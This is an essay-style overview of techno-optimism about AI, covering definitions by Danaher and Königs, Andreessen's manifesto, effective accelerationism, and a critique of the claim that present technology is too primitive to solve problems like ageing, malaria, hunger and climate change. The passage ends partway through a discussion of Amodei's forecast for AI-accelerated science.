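# Techno-optimism about AI and the argument that present technology is too primitive to solve humanity's problems

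## What techno-optimism claims

Techno-optimism is the view that technology plays a key part in making the world go well. Techno-optimists about AI usually argue that existing tools have not solved cancer, ageing, climate change and poverty, that a sufficiently capable AI could, and that every year of waiting therefore prolongs the harm these problems cause. Many conclude that companies and governments should develop AI quickly. Safety-focused critics often share the hope for cures and cheap energy but object to the haste, because they think that building very capable AI before anyone knows how to control it creates dangers, some of them irreversible.

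eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (September 2026) described a debate about AI that had hardened into "warring camps", with a cautious middle between them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had already noticed people online using "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults. Hostile observers tend to state the optimists' case in its most sweeping form. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes it as the belief that AI will solve all of humanity's problems, and that building it as fast as possible, with whatever resources that takes, is therefore a moral imperative. An optimist need not claim nearly so much, and much of the confusion comes from treating "techno-optimism" as the name of a single belief.

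A few terms recur on both sides. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term prospects. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The most alarming safety argument draws on all three ideas and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their 2025 book, which The Argument reviewed in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they contend that the leading companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Other safety-focused writers think the odds of disaster are much lower but still high enough to justify slowing the work, attaching conditions to it or redirecting it.

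### Danaher's definition and argument

Philosophers have seldom asked exactly what techno-optimists believe. John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* (2022) develops a definition by reversing the philosopher Paul Prescott's account of pessimism. Prescott described pessimism as a stance, meaning a set of attitudes and beliefs that a person maintains over time, committed to the view that the bad prevails over the good. For Danaher, an optimist holds that the good does or will prevail over the bad, and a techno-optimist holds that technology plays a key role in ensuring that it does. By technology he means mainly material tools that people use to solve problems and reach goals. He also means a society's technological production as a whole, so being fond of mobile phones does not by itself make someone a techno-optimist.

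The phrase "key role" is vague on purpose, because the stance comes in several strengths. Danaher sorts them along three dimensions:

| Form | How far the good prevails | How certain this is | What part technology plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

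He allows people to mix entries from different rows, and they often do in the debate over AI. For example, someone may think it merely possible that superintelligence will bring an age of immense plenty. Her optimism is strong in the first column and weak in the second.

To defend any of these forms a person needs an argument, and Danaher supplies a template for it. He takes three of its parts from Margaret Boden, who in 1966 set out what a rational optimist must have, and adds the one about technology:

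1. Techno-optimism is the correct stance if two things are probable: that the good prevails over the bad, now or in the future, and that technology has a key part in bringing this about.
2. The facts, present or future, are probably such and such (the facts premise).
3. The criteria for judging whether the good prevails are such and such (the values premise).
4. Given those facts and those criteria, the good probably prevails (the evaluation premise).
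5. Technology probably plays a key role in making this so (the technology premise).
6. Therefore techno-optimism is the correct stance.

For AI, the argument might begin with factual predictions that within a few decades AI systems will do most of the work of scientific research, and that their discoveries will cure the main fatal diseases and make clean energy cheap. Judged by the values of health, long life and freedom from poverty, such a future contains far more good than bad. AI plays a key role in bringing it about because human researchers with present tools would not get there soon, if at all.

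This argument includes no claim about speed. A person could accept all of it and still prefer that superintelligence arrive in forty years instead of five. To argue for haste, she needs the further premise that people lose more by waiting than they gain in safety.

Some critics reject the template's values, arguing that a much longer life might be tedious and that treatments only the rich can afford might split society in two. Danaher replies on the optimists' behalf that they can appeal to so many different values, from life expectancy to education, that a critic who denies all improvement ends up denying that anything is valuable. Another objection is that people get used to whatever they have and then want more, so technology may never leave them feeling better off. Danaher accepts this for subjective satisfaction but not for much else, since someone who lives to 150 is better off than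 someone who dies at 70, even if both are equally dissatisfied.

Environmental critics challenge techno-optimism on factual grounds. Optimists point out that an aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. The critics answer that savings on each can do not reduce the total when people make many more cans, and that total use of most resources has kept rising, along with carbon emissions. Danaher also grants that material technology is not enough without good institutions. He concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, but that a modest version based on human agency may be defensible.

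Optimism about the future can go with pessimism about the present. Steven Pinker and similar writers think that the good already prevails, and some of them mostly want to protect what people have. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, expect a far better future but are often gloomy about the present, in which everyone decays and dies. The argument that present technology is too primitive to solve humanity's problems fits the transhumanist outlook, because it depends on the present being bad.

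### Better, or good overall?

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks that Danaher asks too much. By ordinary standards, someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is a techno-optimist, whether or not she has a view about the total balance of good and bad in the world. The demand seems even stranger for single technologies. An enthusiast for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need only expect it to do more good than harm. Königs adds that people argue about techno-optimism to decide whether to encourage technological development or restrain it, and for that they must know whether it makes things better or worse.

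Danaher anticipated this complaint and gave reasons for the stricter standard. A future exactly like a rather miserable present, except that everyone gets one more ice cream a week, would be an improvement but hardly a reason for optimism. If the optimist requires substantial improvement instead, she has to say how much is substantial, and Danaher thinks the only non-arbitrary answer is enough for the good to outweigh the bad. Comparisons with other possible worlds are also unstable, since any world can be compared with both better and worse ones.

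A more serious example shows the difference between the two definitions more clearly. Suppose illness, hunger and war make most lives bad. AI-designed medicines then halve the burden of disease, but hunger and war continue, so most lives remain bad. Königs would count someone who foresaw this as a techno-optimist, but Danaher would not. Königs's definition is more useful for deciding whether to build the medicines, because they would spare people a great deal of suffering, and it would be perverse to withhold them because the world would still be bad overall. Danaher's definition is more useful for judging the sweeping promise that AI will solve humanity's problems. Someone who makes that promise is predicting a good world, and halving the burden of disease would not make the prediction true.

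The accounts also differ in the other direction when a technology is risky, because Danaher's can count someone as an optimist whom Königs considers a pessimist. Königs refines his view to take into account the probability and value of every possible outcome. He proposes that a techno-optimist, weighing these together, thinks people should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. He then describes a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good on balance and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Someone who believes this about AI is a pessimist about AI, he says, even though she expects it to turn out well. Yet she could meet Danaher's conditions for moderate optimism, which require only that a good outcome be more probable than not.

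Königs is surely right on this point, at least where the definition is meant to guide a decision. He admits that he cannot answer the harder question of how small the risk of extinction must be before people should welcome superintelligence. His test also compares having a technology with not having it, whereas much of the argument about AI is about whether to have it now or later.

### Determinism, acceleration and markets

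Three other beliefs accompany techno-optimism so often that people mistake them for it. Technological determinism is the view that people cannot control at least some of the processes by which technologies develop. A determinist may expect those processes to save humanity or to ruin it. Danaher thinks determinism can tempt optimists, especially those who think badly of human nature, because an unstoppable process seems a firmer basis for hope than human choice. Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological development, especially of AI. Faith in free markets is a belief about which institutions produce good technology, and an optimist might equally trust public laboratories.

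Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) combines all of these claims. Andreessen co-founded the web company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the essay on 16 October 2023. He writes that everything good depends on growth, which has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he argues, only technology can sustain growth. He claims that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or earlier technology caused it, and cites precedents such as vaccines against pandemics and the Green Revolution against starvation. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together. He also argues that slowing AI costs lives.

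All this is a strong form of techno-optimism. Andreessen supports his case for markets with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never gather the knowledge that buyers and sellers hold between them. Markets and technology combine into what Andreessen, borrowing from the philosopher Nick Land, calls the "techno-capital machine", which never ends and "spirals continuously upward". This language is deterministic, but Andreessen also endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is open and people are responsible for it. These ideas do not fit together well, because nobody needs to propel a machine that never stops. If the upward spiral depends on people's choices, it is fair to ask what they should choose, including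 whether to take precautions.

Andreessen names a series of bad ideas as enemies, and says that a campaign of demoralisation against technology has used labels such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Anyone who accepts his whole position must therefore regard worry about human extinction as hostility to technology.

The essay drew many replies. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected Andreessen's assurances that his philosophy was neither political nor utopian. VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes techno optimist manifesto* summarized the central claim as the view that progress powered by free markets will invariably make society better. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, counted the economists Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans among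 the friendlier respondents and the columnist Ezra Klein among the critics. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called his own feelings "warm, but nuanced". He thinks that the direction of technological development matters as well as its amount, and that pursuing profit will not by itself lead to the right direction. He builds this view into a programme of defensive accelerationism.

The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto and then analyzed most of its claims separately. His Noahpinion essay, *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, distinguishes two kinds of optimism. "Positive" optimism is the belief that plenty of useful technology remains to be discovered, and "normative" optimism is the belief that new technology will make the world better. Smith expects huge advances in autonomous drones but also expects armies to be their main users, so he is a positive optimist about drones without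 much normative confidence. Each kind of optimism can be passive or active. Passive optimists think the good result will come whatever people do, while active optimists think it will come only if people take the right steps. Smith holds both the positive and the normative view, with reservations, and is mostly active about each.

The manifesto's belief in an endless upward spiral is passive optimism, while its call to build is active optimism. Its claim that AI can cure diseases is positive, but its claim that a world with such an AI would be better is normative and needs a separate argument. Most safety-focused critics do not dispute the positive claim, and they fear AI because they expect it to be that capable.

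Smith and Andreessen also draw opposite lessons from the same economic observation. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society, and concludes that innovation in a market is a form of philanthropy. Smith agrees about the spillover but argues that if inventors keep so little, too few people will invent, so governments must pay for research that markets neglect. He cites the Human Genome Project and the Covid vaccines as examples of public-private work. He also defends competent bureaucracy and even some monopolies, both of which Andreessen lists as enemies, and regards sustainability as a goal of technology. The critic Dave Karpf, in his newsletter The Future, Now and Then, found Smith's version of techno-optimism more defensible than Andreessen's and suggested that Smith was really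 a "tech pragmatist" who had not yet adopted the name.

One part of Smith's case fits AI poorly. He values technology because it gives humanity more choices, and he thinks scientists who refuse to build something lack faith in society's ability to choose well. That is a fair description of refusing to build nuclear weapons, but the worry about alignment is different. A superintelligence that did not do what anybody intended would take choices away from society, however wisely society meant to use them.

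### Effective accelerationism

The most radical version of techno-optimism is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. A Twitter user called Beff Jezos, later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, announced it in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the reception as part positive, part critical and part baffled. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that has taken AI risk seriously. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a conversation recorded in March 2023, Beff recalled that the founders had decided to "troll them a bit". Andreessen put Beff Jezos and his fellow founder bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints".

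*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text of effective accelerationism (e/acc) from July 2022, bases its argument on physics. It claims that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one such arrangement, intelligence is a faster one, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. In this view, regulators cannot steer a system this complex because their models of it are too simple, and they make it less able to adapt by suppressing variety. The text concludes that people should let markets find the uses of new technology and help the process along.

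A reader who accepts the physics may still wonder why anyone should act on it. A commenter beneath the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The notes also express no particular allegiance to biological life, and some of the movement's members call themselves post-humanists. Their values therefore differ from those of someone who wants AI to cure her mother, since a future in which machines replaced people and spread to the stars could count as success. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". This determinism again makes it hard to see what the acceleration is for. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects to this presentation of a choice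 as inevitable.

### Optimists on the safety side

Someone can be optimistic about technology and still worry about AI safety, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *Are you anti-technology?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even applaud the industrialisation of London, despite the coal smoke and lung disease, because it raised living standards for everyone. They make an exception for superintelligence because it puts the whole species at risk, which they distinguish from risking your own life or the lives of customers or bystanders.

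Katja Grace, who has argued for slowing AI, makes a similar point in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She says that opposing a technology likely to destroy the world is no more Luddite than refusing to use radioactive toothpaste. She also thinks that narrow AI systems, built for particular tasks, may be more valuable than general ones for much of what people want, including longer lives.

Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, argued in *The technology bucket error* (2023) that the general question of whether technology is good is badly posed. Fire, ploughs, computer viruses and glucose monitors for diabetics are all technology, but they have so little in common that nobody can predict what AI will do from either "technology is good" or "technology is bad". She accuses enthusiasts of quietly leaving nuclear and chemical weapons out of the count. Some readers thought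 she went too far. One defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb like "lying is bad", sound in most cases and open to correction by strong evidence. Another insisted that the record of all technology is the only evidence there is, because no artificial general intelligence exists yet to examine.

The rule of thumb seems reasonable, and it shifts the burden of proof onto those who want an exception, though that burden is not impossible to meet. Elmore can accept the rule and still ask what a mind more capable than ours could do, and whether anyone could correct a mistake. In the same discussion, one commenter thought that AI "may well be the best technology ever", but that its existential risk was far too high, and supported careful regulation. Another reader said that supporting technology except for AI is an unusual position because it matches none of the standard political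 divisions.

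## The argument that present technology is too primitive

Anyone who wants AI developed quickly has to explain the hurry, and techno-optimists often begin with the shortcomings of the tools people have now. Doctors cannot stop ageing, and engineers cannot yet make clean steel as cheaply as dirty steel. No single author seems to have set out the whole argument. It appears in interviews and manifestos, usually in a sentence or two that leaves most of the steps unstated. A reconstruction might run as follows:

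1. Some problems are so grave that humanity must solve them.
2. Today's tools cannot solve them at any feasible effort.
3. Better technology could solve them.
4. Nothing else, such as collective action or changed behaviour, will solve them in time.
5. Therefore technology must advance quickly.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4. Someone who denied it could agree that present tools are inadequate and still recommend treaties, taxes or a change of diet. It is also the only premise that mentions time, so it alone supports the word "quickly" in the conclusion.

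### Hassabis, Andreessen and Deutsch

Demis Hassabis has come closest to stating the whole argument. He runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him what the world might look like if all went well. Hassabis hoped for cures for perhaps all diseases and for new sources of energy. He did not think anything except more technology would solve climate change, because he doubted that people would get "collective action together quick enough". He said he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and he compared AI to the cavalry.

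Hassabis also explained why he expects a few advances to solve many problems. If AI helped researchers master fusion, superconductors and the best possible batteries, clean energy would cost almost nothing. Countries could then afford to desalinate seawater, which would end water shortages. He calls such advances "root-node problems" because so much else depends on them. But he says AI will bring these benefits only if people build it properly, and he worries about malicious users and about keeping control of the systems themselves. In 2022 he had told the same interviewer that he would not advise moving fast and breaking things.

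Andreessen attaches no such condition. His remark that medicine is in the stone age supports premises 2 and 3, and he follows it with a list of causes of death that AI could fix, from car crashes to friendly fire in wartime. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* criticized his list of enemies but said that this passage on its own would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovating. That seems generous, because the passage describes only benefits and so cannot show that they exceed the risks. It also compares today's medicine with a possible future medicine, and medicine could be primitive by that standard and still have much unused capacity.

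The argument's philosophical basis comes from David Deutsch, a physicist whom Andreessen quotes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they find out how. It follows that evils persist because people lack knowledge. In a passage titled *The Principle of Optimism*, he writes that attempts at improvement always fail because "we did not know enough, in time". He extends this to death, writing that if any earlier society's experiment in optimism had lasted, "you and I would be immortal" (quoted in Goodreads, *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*).

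Deutsch's thesis strongly supports premise 3, that better technology could solve the problems, but it fits less well with premise 4, because knowledge includes more than machines. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, Deutsch extended the thesis to war, which he thinks people can abolish. They might well do that with a new kind of treaty and no new machine. The thesis is also so broad that it is hard to see what could count against it. If a rich country lets people die of a disease it knows how to prevent, Deutsch can reply that its citizens lack moral or political knowledge. Perhaps they do, but nobody would ordinarily call that a shortage of technology.

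### Three meanings of "cannot"

Premise 2, that today's tools cannot solve the great problems, sounds like one claim. In practice people use "cannot" in three ways, and each points to a different remedy:

- Nobody knows a solution, so researchers must find one.
- People know a solution, but it is too slow or too costly. Somebody must make it cheaper or pay for it.
- People know an affordable solution and have not adopted it. The remedy is mostly political, although a better product may help.

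The case for new technology is strongest where nobody knows a solution and weakest where people neglect one they could afford. Five common examples spread out across the range:

| Problem | Main obstacle | What people have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | No known solution | Treatments for single diseases of old age | A treatment for ageing itself |
| Climate change | All three | Solar and wind power, nuclear power, batteries | Cheap clean steel and cement, proven carbon removal, political will |
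| Malaria | Cost | Bed nets, drugs, two vaccines | Money, and successors to drugs and insecticides that are losing their effect |
| Asteroid impact | Incomplete adoption | Telescopes and a tested way to deflect an asteroid | A finished survey, and a defence at short notice |
| Hunger | Incomplete adoption | Enough food for everyone | Peace, income and distribution |

Ageing fits the optimist's argument best. The United Nations put world life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2024. The longest reliably recorded life ended in 1997 at the age of 122, and nobody has matched it since, despite later advances in medicine. Nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing as a whole in people. But existing knowledge could do more even here. People can stop smoking without new technology, and the World Health Organization (WHO) attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco.

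WHO estimates that malaria caused 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, most of them among young African children. Yet WHO has certified more than forty countries as free of the disease, and since 2021 it has recommended two vaccines. Governments and donors spent about $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half of the $9.3 billion that WHO's strategy called for in 2025. The shortfall is tiny relative to the world economy but enormous for the countries where malaria kills the most people, so whether the solution is "too costly" depends on who pays. Optimists do have a good point about the future, because malaria parasites are evolving resistance to the main drugs, and mosquitoes to the main insecticides, so the present tools will become less effective and researchers will need to replace them.

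The basic tool for deflecting asteroids works. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. But astronomers must find an asteroid before anyone can deflect it. NASA estimates that about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are at least 140 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region, and astronomers have found fewer than half of them. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% by 2020. NASA missed the deadline, and the space telescope it designed for the job will launch in 2027 at the earliest. No existing defence could stop a large comet that astronomers spotted only months before impact.

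Hunger fits the argument worst. Andreessen writes that "We had a problem of starvation" and credits the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution with ending it. Those crops saved a great many lives, but United Nations agencies estimate that 673 million people, about 8% of the world's population, still went hungry in 2024. The world's food supply that year was nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, more than most people need, but war and poverty keep food from those who lack it. In Sudan, where monitors confirmed famine in 2024, both sides in the civil war had obstructed aid. Technology could help by making food cheaper for the 2.6 billion people who cannot afford a healthy diet, but it is less clear what it offers people under siege. "Not adopted" may be too mild a phrase for their situation, since nobody has a dependable method for ending a civil war.

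### How much of climate policy needs new technology

Climate change involves all three obstacles at once. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, models a path on which carbon dioxide emissions from energy reach net zero by 2050. According to the IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*, about 35% of the cuts that this path requires in 2050 come from technologies still in development. That figure is from the agency's 2023 roadmap. It was 46% in the 2021 roadmap, and fell because several technologies had since reached the market or moved closer to it.

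Roughly 65% of the cuts would therefore come from things people can already buy or do. For the other 35%, engineers mostly need to turn prototypes into commercial products, above all in heavy industry and long-distance transport, without needing new scientific discoveries. The IEA thinks that even the most ambitious improvements in its scenario are incremental compared with the original discovery of solar cells, wind turbines or batteries. In the near term, technologies and measures already available can deliver almost all of the cuts, according to the IEA's *Advancing Clean Energy Demonstration Projects*.

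Cost is the main obstacle to cutting emissions in heavy industry. Cement kilns can capture their carbon dioxide, and steelworks can replace coal with hydrogen made using clean electricity. The IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding* projects that in most regions both methods will cost significantly more than conventional ones over the next decade. Since 2020, companies have announced 105 million tonnes of annual capacity for nearly emission-free steel, equal to about 5% of present production, but they have made final investment decisions on only 5% of that capacity. An invention that made clean steel cheaper than ordinary steel would therefore help the climate.

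In other cases the product is ready but few people use it. Of the 640 energy technologies that the IEA tracks, its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) counts about 115 that are on the market but hardly adopted. Almost 80 of these reached the market more than five years ago. Some are expensive. Others face obstacles that no inventor can remove, as when a landlord would have to pay for insulation that lowers only the tenant's heating bill. Andreessen himself calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for virtually unlimited clean energy and regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear plants that President Nixon proposed in 1973. If he is right, the country has had an adequate tool for half a century and has chosen not to use it, which contradicts premise 2 for electricity.

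The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy companies, manufacturers and financiers, draws the opposite conclusion from Hassabis. Its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* calls the energy transition "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". The Commission also estimates that present trends lead to about 2.5°C of warming, so its confidence in existing tools doesn't mean it expects people to use them well.

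Delay can make a problem harder for present technology to solve. The IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot* reports that energy-related emissions reached 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the agency now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5°C. In the 2026 update of the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, warming stays above that level for several decades and falls back below it by 2100 only if people remove carbon dioxide from the air with technologies unproven at large scale. Twenty or thirty years ago, governments could have met the same goal with fewer inventions and more restraint. Hassabis's claim that only more technology will solve climate change is too strong for the cuts due in the next decade, but it has become truer of the long-term goal, partly because earlier collective action failed.

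### Does anything but technology work in time?

An early version of premise 4 dates from 1966, when the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, argued that a "technological fix" is often easier than social reform because it does not require millions of people to change their behaviour. For example, desalinating sea water with cheap nuclear power could relieve a water shortage without asking everyone to use less. Hassabis uses the same reasoning about desalination sixty years later. But Weinberg admitted that such fixes often leave the underlying problem in place. He thought they could allow more time for reform but could not replace it.

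The writer Evgeny Morozov is more critical of the idea. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) he attacked what he called technological solutionism, the habit of treating complex social and political questions as engineering problems with clear answers. He argued that solutionists settle on a kind of answer before asking what the problem is. One of his examples is BinCam, a research project that put a camera in the lid of a kitchen bin and posted pictures of the rubbish to Facebook, so that housemates would recycle more to impress their friends. The camera might work, but its designers had already decided that waste is a matter of individual habit, which takes attention away from what manufacturers sell and how cities collect waste. They had also decided that it does not matter whether people recycle out of concern for others or to score points.

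This charge has to be argued for each proposal separately. It applies to proposing better seed as the answer to famine in a war zone, but has little force against research on cement, since heating limestone in kilns gives off carbon dioxide regardless of politics. Ageing is in between. Whether it is a problem to solve at all is a moral question that research cannot settle, but if people decide that it is, biology is the right place to look.

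Danaher raises a related objection, which he calls the insufficiency critique, that material technology is not sufficient grounds for optimism. People must think of the technology and build it, and they can use it for ill as easily as for good, as they did with the nuclear bomb. A society that wants a good future therefore needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into things that change how people live.

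Danaher worries most about how institutions select ideas. Markets select profitable ideas, and democracies select popular ones. Scientific institutions favour ideas that can be replicated and that peers approve, while regulators favour those that comply with the rules. None of these institutions specifically selects for ideas that make the good prevail, though he grants that profit and popularity may roughly track it. He thinks both tools and institutions are necessary, and neither is enough. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, sketched a helicopter but lacked the technology to build one that could fly.

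The eradication of smallpox is a good illustration. Edward Jenner tested the first vaccine in 1796, yet in 1967, long after most rich countries had eliminated the disease, it still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. That year WHO began an intensified campaign. Its workers had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a two-pronged needle that volunteers could quickly learn to use. They also had a new method, which was to search for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each case instead of trying to vaccinate everybody. Even during the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both supplied vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Neither quarantine alone nor 170 years of vaccination without a worldwide campaign had achieved this.

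Batteries have a similar history. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) traces lithium-ion batteries to publicly funded research in the 1970s and to a patent that the British government paid for in 1981. Later policies created buyers, whose purchases paid for further improvements. The same report describes new equipment, developed with help from government programmes, that can make electricity grids more resilient. It reports that the equipment now works, but that grid companies will not install it widely unless governments change the rules that discourage them from trying anything new. So premise 4 presents a misleading choice, because collective action is one of the ways societies get technology. IEA member countries now do less of it. Their governments spend about 0.05% of national income on energy research, half the share they spent after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

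Optimists reasonably reply that cheaper technology makes cooperation easier. Suppose electricity from coal costs 6 cents a unit and clean electricity costs 10. Each clean unit prevents 5 cents of climate damage worldwide, but only half a cent of that in the country that builds the plant. The world gains 1 cent from the switch, but the country loses 3.5 cents, so each country waits for the others to act. If an invention cuts the price of clean electricity to 5 cents, the country gains 1.5 cents by switching even if no other country does, so a treaty is no longer needed.

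Something like this has happened with solar power. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), around 80% of the world's solar and wind generation now costs less than coal or gas. Countries added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration*. Low cost also protects the technology from changes of government. The Energy Transitions Commission judges that federal policy in the United States has kept the transition there from accelerating but has not stopped it.

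Still, solar power became cheap largely because Germany, China and other countries subsidised it when it was expensive, and manufacturers learned to make it cheaply by making a lot of it. Even with cheap solar power, energy-related emissions rose slightly again in 2025, the year of the record. Clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in energy demand, the Energy Transitions Commission reports. Coal plants that are already running, many of them in Asia, do not close just because solar panels are cheap. Optimists are right that better technology reduces the amount of cooperation people need, but this does not support the stronger claim that technology makes cooperation unnecessary.

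### From more technology to faster AI

Even if the premises hold in a modest form, and several grave problems do need better technology, people do not necessarily need it fast, because the harm from waiting varies from problem to problem. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so a good invention would help more in 2030 than in 2050. Asteroids are less urgent, since NASA knows of none wider than 140 metres with a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years. Ageing sets a deadline for every living person, though not for humanity as a whole, which is why the case for haste relies so heavily on the number of people who die each day. Some optimists add that staying at the present level of technology is itself dangerous.

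Faster invention does not necessarily bring faster relief. Inventors built the first solar cells in the 1880s, but solar power did not supply 1% of the world's electricity until 2015. Only 3% of the energy technologies that the IEA tracks advanced by two stages of development in five years. An optimist may take these delays as a reason to start sooner, since the wait will be long anyway. They could equally be a reason to spend the next dollar on factories, permits and clinics, if those are the bottleneck. The right choice depends on which meaning of "cannot" applies. Faster discovery helps a great deal with ageing, but much less with technologies that are already on sale and that few people buy.

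The argument also leaves out safety, which any case for haste must weigh against the harm of waiting. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Gary Marcus makes this complaint even though he has founded two AI companies and calls himself a techno-optimist. He thinks long-term optimism requires people to recognise the risks and work on them.

The conclusion is also about technology in general, while the people who use the argument usually want AI. The argument's premises would equally justify spending more on malaria vaccines, asteroid telescopes or clean cement. To favour AI, an optimist must add that it is the quickest route to the rest, because it speeds up research in every field at once. That may well be true, but it depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the argument includes no estimate of that. The IEA wrote in 2026 that AI could now accelerate energy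 innovation, though the extent of its real-world effect remained to be seen. AI also competes with other technologies for money. Its share of venture capital rose to almost 30% in 2025, and investment in energy start-ups fell for the third year running, to $27 billion, partly because large investors had turned from energy to AI.

Hassabis's own remarks raise a harder problem. In February 2025, shortly before the TIME interview, he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that a race makes powerful AI harder to keep safe and that rules for it will work only if most nations agree to them. He was not hopeful that they would. "Just look at climate", he said, where he saw countries cooperating less. But if collective action is too slow to deal with the climate, it may also be too slow to make AI safe, and the AI that was supposed to help would then be another danger. Hassabis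 could answer that far fewer parties would have to agree on AI, because only a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced systems, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes premise 4 a claim about how many parties must cooperate on each problem. Asteroid defence would then need no help from AI, because a single space agency can largely provide it.

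## How far AI can speed up science and medicine

An optimist who wants AI specifically, and soon, needs an estimate of how much it would speed up research. The most detailed one comes from Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before AI and now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

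### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, which he thought in 2024 might happen as early as 2026 but could take much longer. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, uses a computer as a person does, and can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It would have no body but could operate laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to do. Many biologists doubt that AI can do more than analyse the data they give it. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, including designing experiments and inventing methods.

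He doesn't expect such a system to transform the world in days. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. In the same way, extra intelligence helps less when something else is in short supply. Amodei lists five things that may be:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
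- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could forecast them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and so do the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some minimum of energy.

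Amodei expects these obstacles to hold AI back severely at first but less over time, because only physical law is an absolute limit. AI might eventually devise experiments on cells that replace experiments on animals, or help build a particle accelerator to supply missing data.

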